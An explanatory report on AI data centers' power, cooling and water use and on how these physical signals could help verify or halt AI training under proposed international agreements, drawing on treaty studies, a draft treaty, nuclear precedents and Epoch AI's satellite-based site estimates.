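# Power, cooling and water use of data centers as means of verifying and halting AI

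## What an AI data center needs to run: electricity, cooling and water

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of computers whose chips specialize in the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Companies use these sites for training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) on large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the trained model to answer requests. Both take a great deal of electricity, which turns into heat that the operator (the company running the data center) must remove, in many places by evaporating water.

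Researchers who design international agreements on AI are interested in a data center's electricity, cooling and water because these are physical and hard to do without. An agreement might cap the computing that anyone may use for training, or require some sites to shut down. An outside verifier would then have to check compliance without relying on the operator's word. Power lines, chillers and water pipes can provide evidence that does not pass through the operator's software. Cutting off electricity or cooling may also be a way to stop a site, since a data center cannot run for long without either.

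### How large the sites are

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the biggest sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its main measure is IT power, the electricity the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overhead. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) as of November 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 MW at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

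These are loose estimates of capacity. The true figure lies within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

To compare sites by computing instead of electricity, analysts use the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets that at 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and divides a site's total peak performance by that figure. Ranked this way, Colossus 2 comes first with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle, which has the most power, drops to third with 818,000. By peak performance, Colossus 2 gets roughly 50% more computing from each megawatt than New Carlisle. Chips differ in how much computing they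 do per watt, and Amazon installs its own Trainium chips while SpaceXAI mainly buys from Nvidia. So a verifier who knew a site's power exactly would still need to know its chips to estimate its computing capacity.

### From the grid to the chip

Most large sites draw power from the public grid through a grid interconnection, the physical and contractual link between the two. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power swings of AI training, describes the path from the grid to the processor. Power arrives from the utility at 13,800 volts. An on-site substation lowers the voltage and feeds switchgear, the heavy breakers that route and isolate circuits. The power then goes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), batteries and electronics that supply power during interruptions. Distribution units pass it on to the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers, and further converters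 lower it to about one volt at the processor.

Some electricity is lost at every conversion. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives losses of 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack's power supplies and 8–12% in the voltage regulators next to the chips. Compounded, these losses consume 15–23% of the electricity before it reaches the computing circuits.

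Some sites generate their own electricity, usually with gas turbines, because waiting for a grid interconnection can delay a project, as Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The Abilene site, for example, is using gas turbines first and a grid connection later. On-site generation is a problem for a verifier who reads the utility's meter, because the meter records only part of the site's electricity use, or none of it.

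Backup power is for emergencies. The UPS batteries carry the load for minutes, then generators, typically diesel, take over for as long as their fuel lasts. The backup system can be large. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites plans for 238 diesel generators at one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic.

The standard measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

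$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total electricity use of the site}}{\text{electricity use of the IT equipment}}$$

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling, lighting and upstream electrical losses take 9–17% of the site's electricity. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the industry body Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW and more. Both figures are averages over time, whereas Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT capacity. Peak PUE tends to be a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

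The IT power in PUE includes losses in the rack's own power supplies and the electricity used by memory, networking and the fans inside servers, so PUE does not show how much electricity goes into computation. For a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies three overheads: 1.53 from the AI chips to the whole server, 1.14 from servers to all IT equipment, and 1.4 from IT equipment to the entire site. The product is 2.44, so the AI chips receive about 41% of the site's electricity. PUE also does not show what kind of computing a site does. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 30134, the international family of standards that includes PUE, does not distinguish AI from other computing.

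### The energy balance

A factory that smelts aluminum stores some of its electricity in the metal. A data center has no such product. The results of a computation hold no useful amount of energy, and the light that leaves through fiber-optic cables is negligible next to hundreds of megawatts. Nearly all the electricity that IT equipment consumes ends as heat, as ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organization, states, and the same is true of the power that goes into pumps, fans, lighting and conversion losses. Averaged over a day or so,

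$$\text{heat out} \approx \text{electricity in} = \text{IT power} \times \text{PUE}$$

With all its equipment at full load and a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle would draw about 1,240 MW and have to release the same amount as heat. The two can differ slightly at any given moment. An operator can chill water at night, store it in tanks and use it the next afternoon, which changes when the heat leaves the site but not the total amount.

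Measuring a data center's heat is therefore another way to measure its electricity use. This helps verification when an operator bypasses the grid meter with gas turbines, because the site still has to release the heat from that electricity, along with the turbines' own exhaust heat. But a heat measurement that agrees with a power measurement only confirms how much electricity the site used. It is not independent evidence about computing, and if power alone cannot distinguish two workloads, total heat cannot either.

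### How the heat gets out

Conventional data centers use around 10 kilowatts per rack, and fans and air conditioning can remove the heat. An Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips, a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, and the newer Vera Rubin version uses 190 to 230. Air can't carry away that much heat fast enough, so operators pump liquid through metal "cold plates" mounted on the chips.

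Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, suggests following the heat through three loops. In the first, coolant picks up heat in the rack and carries it to a heat exchanger. A second loop of water carries the heat from there to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine with an electric compressor. A third loop carries the heat outdoors. When the weather is cool enough, or the coolant warm enough, the operator can skip the chiller and connect the first loop to the outdoor one through the heat exchanger. Engineers call this free cooling, although the pumps and fans still use power.

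The cooling system consumes water at its outdoor end. In an evaporative cooling tower, warm water falls as a spray while fans draw air up through it, and part of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters, and real towers vary around that figure. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled sites with cooling towers in 57 cities and found that they used 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. Water use is lower in cold climates, where the air removes much of the heat by warming up, and higher in hot ones, where the chiller runs more and the tower must also remove the compressor's heat. For a site running at a steady 1,000 MW of IT power, this range equals 9 to 63 million liters a day. Towers also need regular draining to clear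 the minerals that evaporation leaves behind, so they take in more water than they evaporate.

Like a car radiator, a dry cooler uses fans to blow outside air across sealed pipes, so nothing evaporates. The air must be cooler than the coolant, by at least 5 °C according to Masanet's rule of thumb, so coolant at 45 °C needs outside air no hotter than 40 °C. On hotter days, the operator has to run a chiller. An air-cooled chiller also evaporates no water, but it uses more electricity than one with a cooling tower. Historically, operators could therefore save water by using more electricity, or the reverse.

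"Closed-loop" cooling, a phrase common in company announcements, means that the same liquid keeps circulating, not that the site uses no water. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW site takes 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. After that, the loop needs only occasional refreshing. But a site can have a closed loop at the chips and still evaporate water outdoors. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, describes an AI site under construction whose liquid cooling "recirculates the same water" but which still needs up to 8 million gallons (30 million liters) a day in the hottest weather, because evaporation then helps cool the facility.

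Data centers are moving toward cooling that uses less water. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems can run on water as warm as 45 °C, and Zhang and colleagues find that at that temperature dry coolers alone would suffice for 99.5% of the year on 77% of the world's land area. To work in every climate zone, evaporative towers need systems that tolerate 33 °C water, while dry coolers need systems that tolerate 49 °C water. Water use is therefore the signal that an operator can most easily remove by design, and operators may do so for ordinary commercial reasons rather than to hide anything. High water use suggests that a site produces a lot of heat, but low water use is only weak evidence that it produces little.

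### Finding, checking, confirming and stopping

A verifier might use data centers' need for electricity, cooling and water to find a site, check what a known site is doing, confirm that a site has stopped, or stop one that is running.

Large data centers are easier to find than small ones. Their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors or open to the air, usually alongside rows of generators and a substation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as the computing needed for a dangerous project falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to examine. Monitoring chips in known places gets more expensive but does not fail in the same way. Finding a data center also does not reveal what it is used for. Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data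 centers from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses the sites it has mapped.

Checking a known site requires instruments close to the equipment, and the evidence on how well they work is mixed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposed energy monitoring, arguing that energy use is directly related to computing, but the relation is loose. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, even a perfect power record could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. Power measurements can still reveal the kind of work. Training keeps thousands of chips in step, so a site's power can drop toward its idle level and recover within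 seconds, whereas power use for inference follows users' daily habits. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect synchronized training hidden in a declared inference workload.

A chip without power computes nothing, so a verifier who sees no power reaching the chips can confirm a stop without interpreting patterns in power use. Low power use is harder to interpret because idle equipment still draws 20–25% of full power, according to Mughees and colleagues. A site drawing a quarter of its usual load might have every chip switched on and idle, or three-quarters of them unplugged and the rest running at full power. A verifier would therefore want to see that the computing equipment draws no power from any source, and to keep watching. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, the operator powers off hardware where monitoring cannot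 give assurance, and the verifier continuously checks that it stays off. These checks still provide no evidence about chips that the operator has moved to another site.

Whoever can cut off all of a site's power can stop it without understanding its workload. A verifier may be able to measure the site's power use accurately but have no legal or physical means of cutting it off. Cutting the grid connection alone may not stop a site, because the site may have other power supplies. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centers there to move about 1,500 MW of load from the grid to their backup systems. That demand disappeared from the grid, although the sites had switched to their own power.

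## What proposed AI treaties would use power and heat signals for

No AI agreement in force gives foreign inspectors access to a data center's power meter. Ideas about how an agreement might do this come mainly from four studies published in 2024 and 2025 and one full draft treaty. All of this work is policy analysis, based on technical literature, arms control precedents and, in some cases, expert interviews. The researchers did not test any method against someone trying to evade it.

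The earliest study, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil, Tom Reed and two colleagues, examines ten methods for detecting two violations: training an AI system in breach of agreed limits, and building or running a data center in breach of them. Five are "national technical means", the arms-control term for ways of checking a treaty without access to the other country's territory. These are remote sensing (mostly satellite images), energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, though whistleblowers fit the term only loosely. Three more are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report where they are or how their owner uses them.

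*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates several dozen verification methods for feasibility. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), sorts its methods into six layers, each meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

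| Study | Signal | Violation it should reveal | Access it needs | Evidence to back it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Visual and infrared satellite images | An undeclared data center | None | Intelligence, energy monitoring, chip tracking |
| Wasil and colleagues | Electricity use on the grid | An undeclared data center, or unreported training at a known one | Stolen grid data, or measuring devices on the grid | Customs records of computer imports |
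| Scher and Thiergart | A site's power use compared with its chips | Undeclared chips at a declared site | A power reading and a list of chips | Inspectors' chip counts |
| Baker and colleagues | Off-chip power sensors | Undeclared work at a declared site | Sensors throughout the site | Re-running samples of the declared work |
| Harack and colleagues | Visible investment in power and computing | A large build-up | None | Cooperative checks inside data centers |

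### Looking for undeclared sites

Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because computing equipment gives off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching how the temperature changes, since chips run around the clock and a data center may therefore stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Neither study tested its idea on real images. Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade remote sensing, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Hiding the heat from satellites is therefore possible but burdensome, and it could make the project harder to keep secret in other ways. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience with underwater data centers, and an operator who hired one would add to the people who could report the project.

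Scher and Thiergart rate both visual and infrared satellites "High, <1 year", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle and that designing the method and putting it into use would take less than a year. The ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their ratings. They are pessimistic about how many hidden sites the satellites would find, which the ratings don't cover, and recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for secret data centers.

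Wasil and colleagues say a state could monitor another country's electricity use by obtaining its grid records through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. It would then look for a large load that no declared site explains, or for a known data center that uses more power than its reported work should need. As a precedent, they cite economic research that compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to judge whether the official figures were exaggerated. That research could use national totals, but finding one data center takes much more detailed figures, which Wasil and colleagues expect to be hard to get. An operator could also put the site inside a power plant or pass its consumption off as that of another energy-intensive industry. They describe energy monitoring as "unproven in practice" and expect it to catch only large violations unless the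 measurements become more precise.

The 2025 studies give these outside signals a smaller role. Baker and colleagues list satellite images, including infrared ones, among 15 supplementary methods, which are either very limited in scope or clearly possible for a state to get around. The images would mainly help inspectors choose which sites to visit. Harack and colleagues say that methods that need no cooperation can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but can't reliably reveal what the computers do. This caution rests partly on a deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training across distant sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case small data centers would matter as well as large ones.

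### Checking declared sites

The simplest check at a declared site is what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. The verifier counts the chips, calculates how much power they should draw and compares that with the meter reading. By their figures, an H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them should draw about 13 MW. If the meter on the IT equipment read 16 MW, the extra 3 MW could be going to about 2,300 undeclared H100s, to ordinary servers or to older, less efficient chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that mixtures like these make the method difficult. A matching total isn't conclusive either, because if the declared chips were half idle, undeclared ones could be using the rest of the expected power.

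Baker and colleagues want finer measurements. They adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the operator did the work it declared, confirming that this work obeys the rules, ruling out undeclared work at declared sites, and ruling out undeclared sites. Off-chip sensors are meant for the third task. They would record power use, and perhaps temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The verifier would then look for signs of hidden work, such as declared work that took longer or used more power than it should have, or measurements whose detailed pattern doesn't match the declared work.

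Under the plan by Baker and colleagues, the verifier accounts for computing. They considered accounting for electricity but decided against it, because electricity has so many other uses that the checks would have to intrude on far more of the economy. Power readings only help to estimate how much computing took place. They can't confirm that the operator did the work it declared, since chips that were busy for the right number of hours might have been training a different model. The plan therefore combines the sensors with re-running. The operator supplies detailed records under secure conditions, and computers that both sides trust repeat random segments of the work to check whether the results are approximately the same.

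This method requires a lot of access to the data center. The operator would need to check that the sensors are not spying devices, and the verifier would need to check that nobody has tampered with them. Keeping the margin of error small might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every AI chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The verifier would also need to know how fast a given job should run on given hardware and how much power it should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Without a good estimate, an operator could declare inefficient work and use the spare computing capacity for something else. Even a well-built system would leave a relatively small share of computing unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues therefore think the method suits the early stages of an agreement, before better algorithms let a violator do more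 with that share.

However good the sensors are, they do nothing about undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will choose whichever task the verifier performs worst, so that roughly

$$P(\text{detection}) \approx \min(P_1, P_2, P_3, P_4)$$

where each term is the chance of catching a violation that falls under one of the four tasks. Suppose sensors would catch hidden work at declared sites nine times out of ten, while the search for undeclared sites would succeed three times out of ten. The violator would build an undeclared site, and the overall chance of detection would be about 30%. The formula ignores violators who commit several small violations of different kinds.

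States may refuse to share records of their AI work, even under secure arrangements. A verifier could then try to recognize training from the pattern of power use alone. Scher and Thiergart expect a state to be able to defeat this, for instance by accepting a 20% slowdown to make training look like inference. They propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, record their power use at the same time, and later check new readings against that baseline. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the study repeats this proposal but cautions that indirect methods are hard to make robust against cheating.

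For a complete shutdown, Scher and Thiergart describe disconnecting a data center from both its main and backup power supplies. The verifier would check the site's power draw, accounting for known on-site generation, and possibly take thermal images. They regard this as a measure for emergencies or transitions, because it also cuts off computing for any hospital, bank or other business that uses the same building. Keeping AI chips in separate buildings would reduce this disruption. The operator could also unplug only the AI chips, and cameras or inspectors could confirm this, for example by seeing that the chips had been taken out of their server racks and stacked on a table.

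### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The coalition's technical body could order a pause if monitoring found worrying capabilities.

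The draft would let countries keep their AI chips and let data centers keep running existing models, but it prohibits any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single Nvidia rack of 72 chips exceeds the limit. The coalition would locate existing chips and consolidate them, so an operator with a larger cluster outside a monitored facility would have to accept monitoring or move the chips. At least at first, inspectors would have continuing physical access.

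Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place would let a country that abandoned the agreement start a prohibited project quickly. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other countries much longer to respond. They accept the shorter warning time to preserve the use of existing AI, and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

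The limit of 16 is meant to make a prohibited run impractically slow. The draft counts an H100 as 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the time to reach the ban at full speed is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

At half of peak speed, it would take four years. The same cluster could reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in about a week at full speed. The limit on cluster size is therefore much better at preventing the largest runs than at making people report medium-sized ones.

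In this design, power monitoring is one of several ways to locate existing chips, alongside supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The draft's definition of national technical means also includes thermal images. Power monitoring might help the coalition find large data centers during its first search, but it couldn't enforce the 16-chip limit from outside, because 16 H100s draw only about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as two conventional server racks.

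### Nuclear precedents

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the articles of their draft, but say a precedent shows that states can implement a measure, not that it will work. They also set a higher standard than arms control has met. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which left, all acquired nuclear weapons. The draft treats the creation of even one superintelligence as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so a similar record would count as failure.

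The IAEA uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The same method would work fairly well for declared data centers. If a state declared a 50 MW site and images showed cooling equipment for 200 MW, the verifier could ask about the difference and send inspectors to the site. The method is weaker when there is no declaration to check against the images. Wasil and colleagues mention that the Open Nuclear Network, a nongovernmental group, used commercial images to find new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. But the group already knew where Lop Nur was, whereas a verifier would first have to find an undeclared data center.

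The IAEA also verifies design information by comparing a facility with its plans, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at AI data centers to rule out rooms with undeclared chips. Inspectors could check electrical and cooling capacity against the plans at the same time. However, many large data centers are already built. Operators can also replace the chips in a hall without changing the building, so inspectors could learn little from a correct floor plan about how much computing the hall contains a few years later.

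New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors counted things such as the warheads on a missile. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but verifying what the chips do is harder, because an operator can switch from permitted inference to prohibited training as soon as the inspectors leave. A closer precedent is the continuous monitoring that the earlier START I treaty provided for at certain facilities, which permanently installed power sensors would provide at data centers. The 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons is a precedent for numerical limits, but seismometers in other countries can estimate the size of an explosion, while no instrument abroad can measure the number of operations in a training run.

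START also barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. Wasil and colleagues think a similar commitment would make remote sensing of data centers more effective. It would be harder to write for AI, because operators have ordinary commercial reasons to choose gas turbines and dry coolers, which also remove evidence, while a cover that hides a missile from satellites has few innocent explanations. MIRI's draft also counts cyber operations as national technical means, so a broad promise not to interfere could seem to forbid a state from defending its own networks. A workable rule would probably have to name the kinds of concealment it prohibits and require operators to declare how each site gets its power and removes its heat.

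## Finding and measuring data centers from satellite images

The treaty studies proposed using satellites but did not test them on real data centers. Epoch AI has used satellite images to study dozens of sites, though for a public database rather than to check an agreement. Its results show that analysts can measure a large data center fairly well from images once they know where it is. The results are much weaker evidence that anyone could find a site whose operator kept it secret.

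### How Epoch AI finds a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media posts or its own earlier list of computing clusters. For example, its researchers first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times.

Satellite images help when the text gives only a rough location. After reading that some of the Amazon sites were in Madison County, the researchers searched images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in, found buildings that could be data centers, and recognized the design from an Amazon site they had studied in Indiana. When a search like this fails, they go back to text, often a permit, for a more precise address. They sometimes find one site while looking for another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they found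 Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity, and by December 3 an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden, because the researchers give priority to large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leave out any that opened before 2024.

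But higher coverage does not show that a search of images alone would work. In each example above, a report or an earlier discovery had already directed the researchers to the area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also started from existing data sources, which it combined to list 403 large sites before validating the list with satellite images. A secret site would have no announcement and perhaps no public permit.

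Software could search larger areas. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss a classifier by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A worldwide search would also need a low false-alarm rate. If the software examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in every thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. By comparison, the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023.

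### From fans to megawatts

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 meters wide, can show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on cooling equipment requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. To measure a site, Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans on top, while a cooling tower has a few large ones. Epoch AI then counts the units and measures the fans.

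A statistical model converts these measurements into cooling capacity. The researchers fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit, with separate models for chillers and towers. The IT power then follows:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

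The formula divides by a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity should be somewhat higher than the IT power. Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives the site's total power.

At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW using standard conversions. The close match validates only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at the site at just 79 MW, less than half of the cooling capacity calculated for that building. Spare cooling towers might explain part of the difference. An analyst who assumed that Google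 had sized the towers to match the computers would have greatly overestimated the IT power.

The model's error range depends on what the researchers compare it with. According to manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Two estimates almost exactly matched known cooling capacities, and the others fell between 77% and 118% of reference values such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. However, the researchers had tuned the model partly on those reference values, so this test is not fully independent. Overall, they put the error within a factor of 1.4 for 80% of estimates.

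With errors of this size, a verifier can use images to detect large false declarations but not small ones. Cooling equipment sized for four times the declared power would be well outside the usual error. If a state declared 100 MW but had installed 130 MW, the images would probably not reveal the difference.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. An operator could choose less visible cooling to weaken the evidence. However, air still has to get in and out of the building, and this becomes harder as each rack uses more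 power, so Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less viable.

Researchers can reduce the error by combining several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, they had six estimates of total power, some based on reports of the site's capacity and others on the cooling equipment or the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW. A verifier could do the same at a declared site, but at an undeclared one the cooling equipment might be the only evidence.

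### From megawatts to computing capacity

To turn IT power into computing capacity, the researchers need to know which chips a site has. Occasionally they have that information, but usually they infer the type from estimates of which chips the owner has been buying, assuming about three months between sale and installation. They then calculate

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

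A data center with 100 MW of IT power can run about 48,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts in a GB200 rack, and the two overheads, which multiply to 1.74, raise that to about 2.1 kilowatts. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the site holds about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,200 per megawatt.

Estimates of computing capacity based on power depend heavily on which chips a site uses. As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google's Omaha site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. The site's power would grow by two-thirds while its computing capacity would be about 4.5 times as large, so each megawatt would support about 2.7 times as much computing.

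The difference between individual buildings is greater still. All five buildings in the projection have 79 MW of IT power, but the first, which opened in April 2024, has about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the fifth would have about 400,000. The projection could be wrong, since the land for the last two buildings was still empty in May 2026 and the estimate assumes that Google fills them with much more efficient chips. But it illustrates how two buildings with the same power and cooling could differ tenfold in computing capacity.

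| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, first building, 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, October 2026 | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2, November 2026 | 946 | 1,110,000 | 1,170 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

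Epoch AI estimated all the figures, including those for the Chinese site in its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Among the sites running in late 2026, computing per megawatt varies by a factor of about 2.5, more than the usual error in the power estimate. An agreement that limited a site's megawatts would therefore limit its computing only loosely, and more loosely each year as operators installed better chips. If it limited H100-equivalents instead, inspectors would need to know which chips the site contained.

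### Huawei's site at Horinger

Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies and local governments publish a lot about them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the South and West zones have many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. In the North zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and the building next to it has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left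 it out.

This left four apparently complete buildings with an estimated 286 MW of IT power capacity. Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each color. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also counts cars parked outside as a sign of operation. Three buildings showed such signs by August 2026. The fourth did not, and is estimated to open in late December.

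The directory lists only 170 MW for the campus because it leaves out the fourth building and assumes the racks in the others are about 76% full. That is a reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. It does not come from the images, which cannot show empty racks.

Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity by assuming that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a plausibility check, the campus would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

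The upper end of the interval is nearly four times the lower end. The estimate is still precise enough to support the article's main conclusion, that Horinger is far behind Colossus 2, the largest American site. The central estimate is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the upper end is about 13%. But the interval would be too wide to check compliance with a limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents, which lies well inside it.

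Horinger was built openly. Huawei's own documentation suggested that it had servers for training and running large models, and land clearing followed an official ceremony in October 2023. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A site built far from those hubs, without a ceremony, would be harder to find.

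### Checking announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks at whether images can reveal an operator's false or misleading statements. It examines two known sites: one that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and the first Colossus data center in Memphis, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI).

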